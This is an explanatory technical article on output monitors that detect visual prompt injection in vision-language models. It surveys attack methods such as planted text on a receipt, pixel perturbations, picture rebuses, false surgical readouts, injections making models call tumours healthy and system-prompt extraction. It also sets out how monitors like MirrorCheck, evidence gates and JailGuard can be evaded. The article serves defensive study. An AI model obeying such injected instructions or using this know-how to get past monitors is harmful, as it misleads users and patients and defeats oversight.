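# Monitoring the outputs of vision-language models for signs of injected instructions

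## How images carry instructions, and what an output monitor can observe

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text or, when connected to tools, actions such as opening a web page. People use VLMs to read receipts and forms, answer questions about photographs, and operate websites from screenshots. Many of those images come from strangers. In visual prompt injection, an attacker places content in an image so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. One defence is an output monitor, which checks the model's answer or proposed action for signs that an injection has worked before the answer reaches the user or the action takes effect.

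### From picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. An image must also become vectors. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, a post by the company's in-house team of attackers, describes how this happens in models such as Meta's Llama 4. Software resizes the image and cuts it into tiles. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns small patches of the image into vectors, and a further step projects those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the user's text together as a single sequence. In Gemma-3-27B, the main model in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the encoder maps an image to 256 tokens, which pass through 62 layers alongside the text.

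Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the process as three functions:

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1,\dots,Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Here $X_1$ might be a photograph and $X_2$ the user's question. Each encoder $E_i$ produces a representation $Z_i$, the fusion function combines them, and the decoder $g$ generates the answer $Y$. None of these functions has an argument for who supplied an input or how much authority it carries. Special tokens mark where an image begins and ends, but they don't determine how the model should treat the content between them. Whether the model acts on a sentence inside a picture depends on what it learned in training. A model that never acted on such text would be less useful, since a user may photograph a handwritten question and want it answered.

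Blocking the tokens where an injected command sits may not stop the command when the document is an image. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted a command in a document given to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with public weights, and blocked the rest of the sequence from drawing on the command's positions. The command asked the model to append a code. When the document was text, blocking reduced the rate at which the model did so from 90.63% to zero. When the same document was a page image, the rate fell only from 53.13% to 46.88%, and Liu and colleagues had to block the whole page to stop it. They attribute this to the vision encoder mixing information between patches before the language model receives it, which leaves traces of the command all over the page.

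### Two kinds of injection

A legible injection is an instruction written as text that the model can read in the image, whether or not a person would notice it. A perturbation injection consists of small computed changes to pixels that push the model towards an output of the attacker's choice, with no readable text anywhere. Jain and colleagues state the second as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(X+\delta),\,Y_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

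The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $X$ that minimizes the loss $L$ between the model's output $F(X+\delta)$ and the target text, without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The usual method is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and use it to adjust them. This requires access to the model's weights, or to a similar model, in which case the change may not work on the target model. Images suit this method well because pixel values vary almost continuously, whereas a text attacker has to choose from a fixed vocabulary of tokens.

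Injected text, like a perturbation, can be hard for people to see. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) wrote words into 500 pet photographs under the same sort of pixel limit, so faintly that people would easily overlook them, and asked LLaVA-NeXT-72B for the animal's breed. With a limit of 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale, the model named the attacker's wrong breed in up to 37.6% of cases, and with 32 steps in 76.6%. Perturbations that Zhu computed on a related smaller model, or on the vision encoder the two models share, reached 12.6% at best. LLaVA-NeXT-72B dates from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but they still show that it is unsafe to assume a person would notice a legible injection.

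### The receipt

One example will serve throughout. A user photographs a receipt and asks a VLM for the total. The receipt reads 23.40. It also carries a printed line, addressed to AI readers, with the instruction to send people to a refund site. A hijacked answer is an answer or action that carries out what the attacker wanted, and here it could take four forms:

- (a) Replacement: the answer advertises the refund site and gives no total.
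- (b) Addition: the answer gives 23.40, correctly, and then the site's address.
- (c) Alteration: the answer gives the total as 32.40.
- (d) Action: the model runs as an agent with a browser, and it opens the site.

Alteration needs a different planted line from the others, or a perturbation, and probably a different attacker, say someone padding an expense claim. It is a near-target injection: the intended result resembles a legitimate answer and contains a harmful or false change. The swapped digits also look exactly like an honest misreading. (An attack may instead leave an answer merely disturbed, changed without giving the attacker anything, a distinction on which *VisInject* (2026) builds its evaluation.)

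The form that is easiest to obtain can vary by model, so a defender can't concentrate on just one. Liu and colleagues measured something close to (a) and (b) on page images. Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its answer with the attacker's fixed phrase in 77.96% of cases and appended the attacker's marker in 5.01%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the reverse pattern, replacing its answer in 0.24% of cases and appending the marker in 47.27%.

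### How often models comply

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the attacker's intended result. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, measured it on commercial models in a setting that resembles (d). They took 100 questions about document images from DocVQA, a standard test set, and gave the model a tool that it was told to call only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker controlled only the image. An attack succeeded if the model called the exact tool the attacker had chosen, with the exact arguments and in a format that would run; stating an intention to call the tool did not count. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 47% of cases on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a companion test, the attacker sought a private detail in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), which forbade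 the model to reveal it. All three models revealed it in at least 90% of cases.

These rates are for an attacker who could send the target model up to 1,600 queries per case and adjust to its responses. Plain written instructions, like those on the receipt, led to the tool call in only 9% of cases on GPT-5.5, 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Opus 4.7. Perturbations computed on other models did worse. Two of the three methods that Chen and colleagues tried never succeeded, and the third succeeded in at most 10% of cases. But the attacker does not need to know the user's question in advance. Injections tuned on one document still worked on another document with a different question in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

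A system prompt rule to treat all text in images as data helped some models more than others. The attack success rate fell to 11% on Opus 4.7 and 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 36% on GPT-5.5. The images were tuned against models without the rule, so an attacker who knew of it could presumably do better. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these rates may not apply to them.

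Two other studies from 2026 seem at first to show the opposite. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in French and answering in German, with one instruction as text and the other in an image. The models followed the text more often, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 300 for Kimi-K2.6. When given only one instruction, they followed it almost every time in either form, so they could read the images. Zhang and colleagues then planted commands in documents and tested each document both as text and as an image. On one of their two benchmarks, switching from text to images cut the attack success rate from 75.0% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

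Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between text and image injections to instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what it is asked, almost entirely using requests given as text. After instruction tuning, the share of injected commands that Qwen3.5-9B followed rose from 2.4% to 69.0% in text and from zero to 4.8% in images. When the researchers trained three other models on harmless instructions that arrived as images, the success rate of image injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points, which is good evidence for their account. It also means that models could become more vulnerable to image injections as developers train them to operate screens, a task that consists of acting on what images contain.

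Liu and colleagues found the same gap with 191 sources and six models. On every model, commands to append a marker or reformat the answer worked less often from a page image than from text. Legibility explains only part of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could identify the command and its target in 91.11% of the page images with an append command, but carried the command out in 37.78%. When the attacker could try eight wordings instead of one, Qwen's gap for append commands shrank from about 37 points to about 3, though GPT-5-nano's gap persisted at every number of tries.

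These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that the same words work less often as an image than as text, because the 47% and 85% are absolute success rates for images alone, reached after a long search for words that work. Where the studies overlap, they roughly agree. Plain instructions in images did poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests too, and when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the attacks found by their automated attackers and human experts, the advantage of images nearly vanished for the strongest models (from 14.3% to 11.9% on Opus 4.7, and from 19.0% to 16.7% on GPT-5.5). The comparison doesn't apply to the receipt anyway, because a photograph has no text version that the defender could convert. The planted line as printed would probably fail against a strong model most of the time, but an attacker who can practice against the model should expect to succeed much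 more often.

### Where an output monitor stands

Defenders can look for an injection at three points: in the input, inside the model, and in the output.

An input filter inspects the image before the VLM answers. The simplest kind extracts printed text with optical character recognition (OCR) and searches it for anything that resembles a command. It would find the line on the receipt. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, study a more capable kind, in which a VLM judges whether the text on a screenshot conflicts with the user's instruction. Two of their six models had nearly identical average precision, a standard measure of how well verdicts separate attacks from clean cases, yet one correctly detected and located nine times as large a share of the attacks as the other. A correct verdict may therefore rest on something other than the injected command. An input filter also has no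 information about what the VLM will do, so it flags the receipt even if the model would have ignored the line and answered 23.40.

An internal probe reads activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector that works this way and produces its result before the model generates a word. It needs access to the model's internals, which a customer who uses GPT-5.5 over the internet does not have. It is also not entirely clear what a probe detects. Liu and colleagues found that models often recognise a command but do not follow it. If this is so, a probe for the presence of a command will disagree on many images with a probe for obedience to it.

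An output monitor checks the model's answer or proposed action, and can compare it with the question and the image. It needs no access to weights. *AVERT* (2026), which was built for perturbation injection, tests the model's answer and passes it through unchanged if the test raises no flag. Across four VLMs and four sets of attacks, it scored higher than two input-side methods on a measure that combines protection with usefulness. In the receipt example, the output would contain an advertisement where a number belongs (a), a number with an unexplained address (b), or a request to open a site that the user never mentioned (d). In case (c), it would contain only a plausible number, and the monitor would have no other evidence unless it checked the image. With an agent, the monitor must also hold the action until the check is complete, because opening a page can't be undone.

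People usually monitor outputs because the input may contain no text to detect. NVIDIA's team showed models picture rebuses. A printer, a person waving and a globe produced code that prints "hello world". A cat and a document produced the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file, and a bin and a document produced a command to delete a file. OCR finds no text in such images, so a keyword filter has nothing to match. Perturbations pose the same problem. The rebus fits neither kind of injection defined above, since it has no letters and no computed noise.

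This argument is conclusive against filters that only read text. It is weaker against input filters in general, because a filter can itself be a VLM, like Lee and Choi's, and could in principle solve the rebus too. NVIDIA's post also gives demonstrations but no success rates. Still, the attacker can choose among letters, pictures and pixels, and may invent a carrier that no filter's designer thought of, but most of what the attacker wants must eventually appear in the answer or the action. If the aim is to get people to the refund site, the site must appear in the output in some form, however the instruction went in. Alteration is harder to detect from the output, because 32.40 appears there too but looks like any other total.

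### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

Most monitors compute a score for each case and flag the case if the score reaches a threshold. Two rates describe the result. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacked cases that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean cases that it flags. Suppose someone tests a monitor on 200 receipts with a planted line and 1,000 ordinary ones (the counts are invented):

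| Threshold | Attacked, flagged | Attacked, passed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 50 | 950 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 140 | 60 | 10 | 990 | 70% | 1% |

The monitor is the same in both rows. Raising the threshold spares 40 honest users an alarm and lets 40 more attacks through. A detection rate on its own therefore tells a buyer almost nothing, since a monitor that flags every receipt detects 100% of attacks. (Attacks are also far rarer in use than in a test like this one, which changes how much an alarm is worth.)

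Thresholds do not transfer well between models. Azov and colleagues tested their detector on Gemma-4-E2B-it, a model they had not used to choose the detector's settings, and then adjusted only the threshold. On images, the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.98. The low first score was mostly due to a badly placed threshold rather than a poor detector.

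For output monitors, "attacked cases" can also mean either attacked images or hijacked answers, and the choice changes the detection rate. At the 47% success rate above, 100 images that attack GPT-5.5 would produce 47 hijacked answers. The other 53 attacks would fail, and many of those answers may be good. A monitor that flagged every hijacked answer and nothing else would score 47% if the testers counted attacked images, and 100% if they counted hijacked answers. With plain written instructions, which succeed 9% of the time, the same monitor would score 9% or 100%. Input filters don't have this problem, because the planted instruction is in the image whether or not the model follows it. Comparing a filter with an output monitor, or one output monitor with another, therefore requires knowing which denominator the testers used.

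## Does the answer agree with what the image shows?

An output monitor can run a semantic consistency check, which tests whether the meaning of an answer agrees with a reference. The reference can be the image itself or the model's answers to altered copies of it, and the two tests are rather different. Comparing an answer with the image requires a definition of agreement between words and a picture.

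Treat an answer $A$ as a set of claims $C(A)$. The image $X$ may support a claim, contradict it or leave it open. The answer agrees with the image when the image supports every claim:

$$\text{agree}(X,A) \iff X \text{ supports } c \text{ for every } c \in C(A)$$

If the receipt shows a total of 23.40, the answer "The total is 23.40" agrees with it, but "The total is 32.40" does not. "The shop opens on Sundays" also fails if the receipt doesn't list opening hours. A looser definition would require only that the answer not contradict the image, but then the advertisement for the refund site would pass, since nothing on the receipt contradicts the claim that the site pays refunds.

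This check depends mainly on the assumption that a hijacked answer contains a claim the image does not support. Normal answers must also usually agree with the image, or the check will raise too many false alarms. Support is harder to judge when the image contains text. A photograph of a printed sentence is evidence that the sentence is there, but whether it supports what the sentence says depends on who printed it. A monitor can't solve this by distrusting all printed text, because some correct answers, such as the total on a receipt, come from printed text.

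### Embedding comparison

The cheapest test uses a pair of encoders that turn images and text into vectors in one shared space. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images with captions, so that an image's vector lies close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The monitor encodes the image and the answer, then computes their cosine similarity:

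$$s(X,A) = \frac{E_I(X)\cdot E_T(A)}{\|E_I(X)\|\;\|E_T(A)\|}$$

Here $E_I$ is the image encoder and $E_T$ the text encoder. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the vectors had two numbers instead of several hundred, an image at (3, 4) and an answer at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while an answer at (4, −3) would score 0. A low score is suspicious, so the monitor flags any answer that scores below a threshold $\tau$.

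This works badly. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, tested it with CLIP on twelve combinations of a model and a perturbation attack. Its accuracy, the share of images it correctly classified as clean or attacked, ranged from 0.51 to 0.62. Half of the images were clean, so random guessing would have scored about 0.50. Most of these attacks should have been easy to detect, because they forced the model to give a caption the researchers picked at random from other pictures. If the test struggles to detect a caption unrelated to the photograph, it is very unlikely to detect an answer with two swapped digits.

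Part of the reason may be that encoders like CLIP capture which words occur in a sentence better than how the words relate. Fares and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models handle positions and verbs poorly and behave rather like bags of words. The attack may also distort the comparison, because attackers often perturb an image to move its vector towards that of a picture they have chosen. If the monitor's encoder resembles the attacker's, the false caption will seem to fit the image well.

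### MirrorCheck

MirrorCheck, the method that Fares and colleagues propose, turns the answer back into a picture and compares the two pictures. The VLM produces a text $t$ from the image $X$. A text-to-image model $G$, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new image from $t$, and an image encoder turns the original and the drawing into vectors. The monitor flags the case if

$$\cos\big(E_I(X),\,E_I(G(t))\big) < \tau$$

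If a perturbation makes a model describe a photograph of a dog as a plate of pasta, the generator draws pasta. The encoder's representations of the drawing and the photograph then have little in common, and the monitor raises a flag. When the model describes the dog correctly, the drawing shows a different dog in a different setting, but the representations are still close enough to avoid a flag because the encoder represents what a picture is about.

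Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The targeted attacks altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and were meant to make the model output captions drawn at random from MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes with descriptions. Other attacks were meant only to make the output wrong. The table gives accuracy for some of the combinations. Its MirrorCheck results are for a version that picks its generator and encoders at random for each image. The last column covers JailGuard, which flags an image when altered copies of it produce diverging answers.

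| Model and task | CLIP, image against answer | MirrorCheck | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, captions | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| BLIP-2, captions | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Img2Prompt, questions | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| LLaVA, questions | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| MiniGPT-4, questions | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Generating an image from the model's answer helps a great deal for captions. Results are mixed for answers to questions, and MirrorCheck does much worse than JailGuard on MiniGPT-4. An answer to a question may give the image generator less to draw than a caption, which describes a whole scene.

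Accuracy also doesn't show the false-alarm rate. Fares and colleagues report detection and false-alarm rates separately for a simpler version with a fixed generator and the average of five encoders. On BLIP-2 captions, it detected 89.1% of one kind of attack with a false-alarm rate of 11.1%, or one clean image in nine. On Img2Prompt, it detected 83.4% with a false-alarm rate of 16.7%. No threshold could fully separate clean images from attacked ones, because their scores overlap. With one encoder, clean BLIP-2 images scored 0.712 on average but ranged from 0.151 to 0.936, while attacked ones averaged 0.439 and ranged from 0.045 to 0.827. The researchers set the threshold where the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the largest margin, which requires examples of the attack that a defender may not have.

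The method can fail completely with the wrong encoder. On UniDiffuser, four of the five encoders each detected between 87% and 92% of the images from a targeted attack. The fifth detected only 36.8% and raised false alarms on 63.6% of clean images, so it flagged clean images more often than attacked ones. The attack had most likely used that encoder. Fares and colleagues foresaw this problem, so they average several encoders and, in the randomised version, also add a little noise to the encoders' weights.

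They then tested an attacker who knows the whole pipeline and computes the perturbation to keep the original and the drawing similar. In one experiment, accuracy stayed above 98% with seven or more random encoders, but the experiment used only ten pairs of images and targets. In another, with a different attack, accuracy was 55% when the defender relied on a single encoder that the attacker knew, 75% with five known encoders, and 85% with noise added to the five. These results make it hard to call the method robust.

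MirrorCheck is best treated as an idea from 2024, tested on models that now look small and old. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used it as a comparison method, but for jailbreaks, where the user is usually the attacker. No independent test of it on visual prompt injection seems to have been published. The original tests on VLMs used only perturbation attacks, so even the best figures above don't show whether it detects attacks that use legible text.

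MirrorCheck would be close to useless on the receipt. An image generator given "23.40" would be unlikely to draw a receipt, so the correct answer would look suspicious. The defender could ask the VLM for a full description of the image and redraw that instead, but the model may describe the receipt accurately and still follow the planted line when the user asks for the total. The redrawn receipt would also look much the same with 32.40 on it. The full procedure adds a delay of about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with a faster and slightly less accurate setting.

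### Checking claims one at a time

Both methods above reduce the whole answer to a single number, which a small false detail barely changes. Another method is to split the answer into claims and check each one against the image with a separate tool. For the claim "The total is 23.40", an OCR program can find the word "total" on the receipt and read the number beside it. The program can misread a digit, but it can't carry out the planted line because it doesn't follow instructions.

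Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, apply this to agents, in a design they call evidence-carrying multimodal agents. Their worry is broader than injection. An agent that misreads an invoice field or believes that a page belongs to its bank may take a harmful action without having followed anyone's command. So they require evidence for the facts on which an action depends, whatever the reason the model believes them. The design has four steps:

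1. The VLM proposes an action, such as clicking a button or sending an email.
2. A schema lists the facts that must hold for that type of action. For a click, a control with the stated label must exist at the stated position, it must match the task, and it must come from a safe source.
3. Separate verifiers inspect the screen. One runs OCR, another reads the page's HTML, and a third reads the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. Each issues certificates that record what it found, where, with what confidence, and how far to trust the source.
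4. A fixed program, the gate, compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the action if every required fact has an adequate certificate, asks the user if evidence is missing but the action is reversible, and blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing.

The VLM's own statements never count as evidence. A model that has swallowed a false claim can repeat it as often as it likes without satisfying the gate. What can still go wrong falls under three headings, and Zhang, Zheng and Yang bound the probability that an unsupported statement gets an action approved:

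$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}] \;\le\; \delta_{\text{schema}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \sum_{p \in U} \epsilon_p$$

The first term is the chance that the schema omits a fact that matters, and the second is the chance that a software flaw lets an action bypass the gate. $U$ is the set of required facts that lack real support, and $\epsilon_p$ is the chance that a verifier wrongly certifies fact $p$. With invented values of 1% for a schema gap, 0.5% for a software flaw and 2% for each of two unsupported facts, the bound is 5.5%. The formula does not make these terms small, but it identifies quantities that are easier to measure than a model's private beliefs.

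In an end-to-end test on 200 tasks that the researchers generated, none of the 140 unsafe actions passed, and all 60 legitimate tasks went through. In a test with a real browser and 120 tasks, none of the 85 unsafe actions passed, and 30 of the 35 legitimate ones did. The other five opened sites that the system could not verify, so it asked the user to confirm them. These results are good, but the samples are small enough that, at 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.67% in the first test and 4.3% in the second. A test on 7,488 recorded tasks also had no failures, but it assumed that every certificate was correct, so it only confirms that the gate follows its own rules.

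An attacker would target the verifiers. Before the researchers hardened them, 15% of 1,500 attacks aimed at the verifiers got past the gate, and afterwards none of 1,700 did. One fix handles characters that look like familiar letters but have different codes. Without it, every attack that drew such characters into an image succeeded. When the researchers attacked two unprotected verifiers together, all 100 attempts passed. Coverage is another weakness. The schemas GPT-5.4 wrote for 12 new tools contained only 46% of the 50 conditions that experts had listed, by a strict count, and finding the rest took further attacks and expert review.

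The gate may well deserve its win over AI judges, but some of that win comes from its list of trusted domains. Zhang, Zheng and Yang had GPT-5.4 judge proposed actions after warning it about untrusted content, and it approved 99.25% of the unsafe ones. The best of four more elaborate versions still approved 79.27%. Rates this high raise a question about what counts as unsafe. In a smaller probe with 30 unsafe actions, a GPT-5.4 judge of another design approved seven, and in four of the seven the user had named the suspicious site in the request. The gate blocked those because the site was not on its list, which the judge did not have.

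### Denied lesions

Comparing the answer with the image ought to work best against injections that make a model deny something plainly visible, such as those tested in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected images of 18 patients, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and stained tissue. Every image showed an obvious malignant lesion that tissue analysis had confirmed. The researchers asked four VLMs to describe each image and ran 594 attacks, in which an added line instructed the model to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. The line was in the text prompt, the image itself or a preceding image.

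A physician then scored whether each answer missed the lesion:

| Model | Lesion missed, no attack | Lesion missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models date from 2024, and the rates with injection pool all three positions of the planted line. The answers fully satisfy the assumption, since "The liver looks healthy" contradicts a picture of a liver with a tumour in it. A second reader who looked at the tissue and ignored the text could in principle have caught every successful attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 17% of lesions without an attack, so a second reader that good would have caught roughly 83% of the successful attacks.

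Clusmann and colleagues used another instance of the same model as a second reader. They gave it the image and the first answer, told it to search the image for malicious content, and let it repeat the answer or write its own. For Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Reka Core, neither this check nor a reminder to behave ethically worked, alone or combined, though on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the reminder cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second reader's failure isn't too surprising, since it read the same planted line and had the same tendency to follow it. A useful second reader must lack the weakness that the attack exploits. A program trained only to outline tumours would qualify because it can't take instructions. So would a physician, and Clusmann and colleagues recommend roughly that kind of review for critical decisions.

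People are poor at spotting planted text but much better at judging whether an answer fits the scene, and an agreement check needs only the second skill. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on surgical video, seems to disagree about relying on the physician. The researchers placed false status messages on video, such as a notice that a detector had found no bleeding. They conclude that human oversight of the display is not a sufficient safeguard, because an attacker can disguise the message as an ordinary equipment readout. On clips with visible bleeding, the disguised messages cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 80% to 50%, exactly as much as conspicuous ones did. But a surgeon who misses a false readout may still notice the blood.

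Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also asked the models to report the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. They propose that a monitor look for a verdict that conflicts with these findings, such as "no bleeding" after a report of active red fluid. This monitor would not need to read the image. But the false message corrupted the findings too. Under attack, o4-mini-high was right about the flow in 37% of runs, the quantity in 33% and the verdict in 37%. The monitor would find no conflict if the findings and the verdict were wrong in the same way.

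The attacks affected colour reports less. Qwen 2.5-VL reported the colour correctly in 87% of attacked runs but reached the right verdict in only 67%, so in at least 20% of runs it must have described the colour of blood and then denied the bleeding. A monitor could have caught those runs, at least on these ten clips. It is unclear how often it would also flag a correct "no bleeding" answer, since most things in a body cavity are red.

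### Hijacked answers that agree with the image

The receipt attack is harder to detect this way than the tumour attack. In form (b), the model gives the correct total and then the address of the refund site. Both are on the receipt, so OCR will find the address the attacker printed, and a claim checker that only tests whether the stated text appears in the image will approve the whole answer. An embedding comparison gives no reason to flag the answer either, since it repeats more of the receipt than a normal answer would. Form (a), the advertisement without the total, passes for the same reason unless the monitor also checks the answer against the user's question.

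The answer also claims that the site really gives refunds, which the image can't support. However, the monitor has no good way to act on this. The image can't show that the shop charged the right amount either, and a rule strict enough to reject the refund claim would reject most of what people want to learn from documents.

*Hallucination as Exploit* provides some direct evidence on this point. Zhang, Zheng and Yang removed only the trust labels from their certificates, so the gate still required evidence for each fact but no longer considered its source. In the test on recorded tasks, all 4,805 unsafe actions then passed, whereas none had passed with the labels in place and certificates assumed correct. For form (d), then, a certificate that the refund address appears on the receipt does not stop the agent from opening the site. The label marking the text as untrusted stops it, and that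 label concerns who may give the agent instructions rather than what the image shows.

A photograph also gives this design fewer sources to compare than a web page does. It has no HTML or accessibility tree, so there is nothing to check the OCR against. When Zhang, Zheng and Yang used only one verifier, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through.

Agreement checks are most useful against form (c). If the receipt shows 23.40 and the answer gives 32.40, an OCR program can detect the difference in a fraction of a second. An attacker can respond with a near-target injection that also provides false support, such as a second, "corrected" total printed on the receipt.

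### Answers with little to compare

Some answers contain too little information to compare with the image. If the user asks whether the receipt includes a tip and the model replies "No", the similarity score will be more or less arbitrary, because the word is no more related to this receipt than to any other picture. The monitor can first combine the question and answer into a statement, "The receipt does not include a tip". A claim checker can check that statement, although it must search the whole receipt to confirm that there is no tip. The statement helps an embedding comparison much less, because "includes a tip" and "does not include a tip" share nearly all their words.

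A checker can also wrongly flag answers that the model calculated. Suppose three friends split the bill and the user asks what each owes. The correct answer, 7.80, doesn't appear on the receipt, so a checker that searches the receipt for it will flag it. To avoid this, the checker has to find the total and repeat the division, which requires the question and some information about how the model calculated its answer.

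A tool call such as "open this address" makes no claim about the image, so it can't be checked against the image directly. The schemas in evidence-carrying agents convert the action into statements that must be true for it to be acceptable. Someone has to write those statements for each tool, and some of them, such as that a click matches the task, can't be verified from the image.

### Honest answers that disagree with the image

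VLMs also hallucinate, producing false statements about images even when nobody has attacked them. An agreement check can't distinguish a hallucinated answer from a hijacked one based on the answer alone.

In the surgical study, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues ran ten clips without bleeding through each model three times in February 2026. With no injection present, o4-mini-high reported bleeding in 3% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 27% and Qwen 2.5-VL in 30%. Ten clips is a very small sample, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and surgical video is probably harder for them than a clean receipt. But even a monitor that detected disagreement with the image perfectly would have flagged 3% to 30% of these clean runs, depending on the model.

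Such a flag can be useful or a nuisance, depending on what the operator wants. A surgeon would want to know that the model had invented a haemorrhage, whether or not an attacker caused the error. A security team looking for attackers would spend its time on videos the model had misread. Since nobody attacked these cases, all of the flags count as false alarms.

Real monitors add their own errors, since unsupported answers are hard to detect even without an attacker. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) compares several detectors of answers with no basis in the image, which it calls mirages. It uses AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing yields 0.5. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a detector that compares the model's responses to two prompts scored 0.635, and one that has the model classify its own case scored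 0.824. A probe of the model's internal activations scored 0.903, but an output monitor does not have access to those activations.

Using a second VLM as the checker adds more errors, because the checker hallucinates too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o missed the lesion in 17% and 22% of the unattacked oncology images, respectively. If two readers had these error rates and their errors were independent, exactly one of them would miss the lesion in 0.17 × 0.78 + 0.83 × 0.22 of cases, or about 32%. A monitor that flagged every disagreement would therefore flag nearly a third of the unattacked images. In practice, the same difficult images would probably mislead both models, which would reduce the disagreements but leave more lesions that neither model reports.

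## Does the answer stay the same when the image is altered?

A monitor can also compare an answer with the model's answers to altered copies of the image. It blurs, crops, recompresses or masks the picture several times, asks the same question about each copy, and measures how much the answers disagree. This requires no second reader and no definition of which answers a picture supports. It does assume that an injected behaviour is more fragile than a true reading of the image, so that an alteration changes a hijacked answer more often than a clean one.

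Slightly blurring an image should make a perturbation injection less effective, because the attacker searched for pixel values that produce the target output and blurring changes those values. A dog in the image would still be recognizable after the same blurring. This reasoning is weaker for legible injections, because printing a sentence doesn't require a search for exact pixel values.

The general procedure has four steps:

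1. Make $n$ altered copies of the image $X$, written $T_1(X), \dots, T_n(X)$.
2. Put the user's question $q$ to the VLM with each copy, which gives the answers $A_i = F(T_i(X), q)$.
3. Measure how far the answers diverge from one another.
4. Flag the case if the divergence reaches a threshold, or take a majority vote and give the user the winning answer.

A flag stops the answer or calls in a person. A vote tries to repair the answer, and the user may never learn that anything was wrong. Either way, the alterations must be strong enough to break the injection and mild enough to leave the correct answer alone. (A monitor can also keep the image and change the question, which tests something else.)

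### JailGuard

The best-known version is *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which has ten alterations for images, including flips, crops, small black masks and colour changes. By default, it makes eight copies of the image and applies one of three alterations at random to each: a blur (probability 0.45), a rotation of up to 180 degrees (0.34), or posterisation, which reduces the number of colour levels (0.21).

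To compare the answers, JailGuard turns each one into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, and computes the cosine similarity $S_{i,j}$ between every two answers. It then rescales each row of similarities to sum to 1, which gives every answer a profile $P_i$ of how it relates to all the others, and measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between profiles:

$$P_i(k)=\frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_{m} S_{i,m}}, \qquad D_{i,j}=\sum_{k} P_i(k)\,\log\frac{P_i(k)}{P_j(k)}$$

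The divergence is zero when two profiles are identical and grows as they differ. JailGuard flags an image if any $D_{i,j}$ reaches 0.025.

If two of three answers are identical and the third is about something else, with an invented similarity of 0.2 to the others, the first answer's profile is (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) and the third's is (0.14, 0.14, 0.71). The divergence between them is 0.86, far above the threshold. But if the answers are "The total is 23.40", twice, and "The total is 32.40", they share nearly all their words, so their similarity might be 0.98. The divergence is then about 0.0002, too low to raise a flag, because a measure that allows for differences in wording also allows for two swapped digits.

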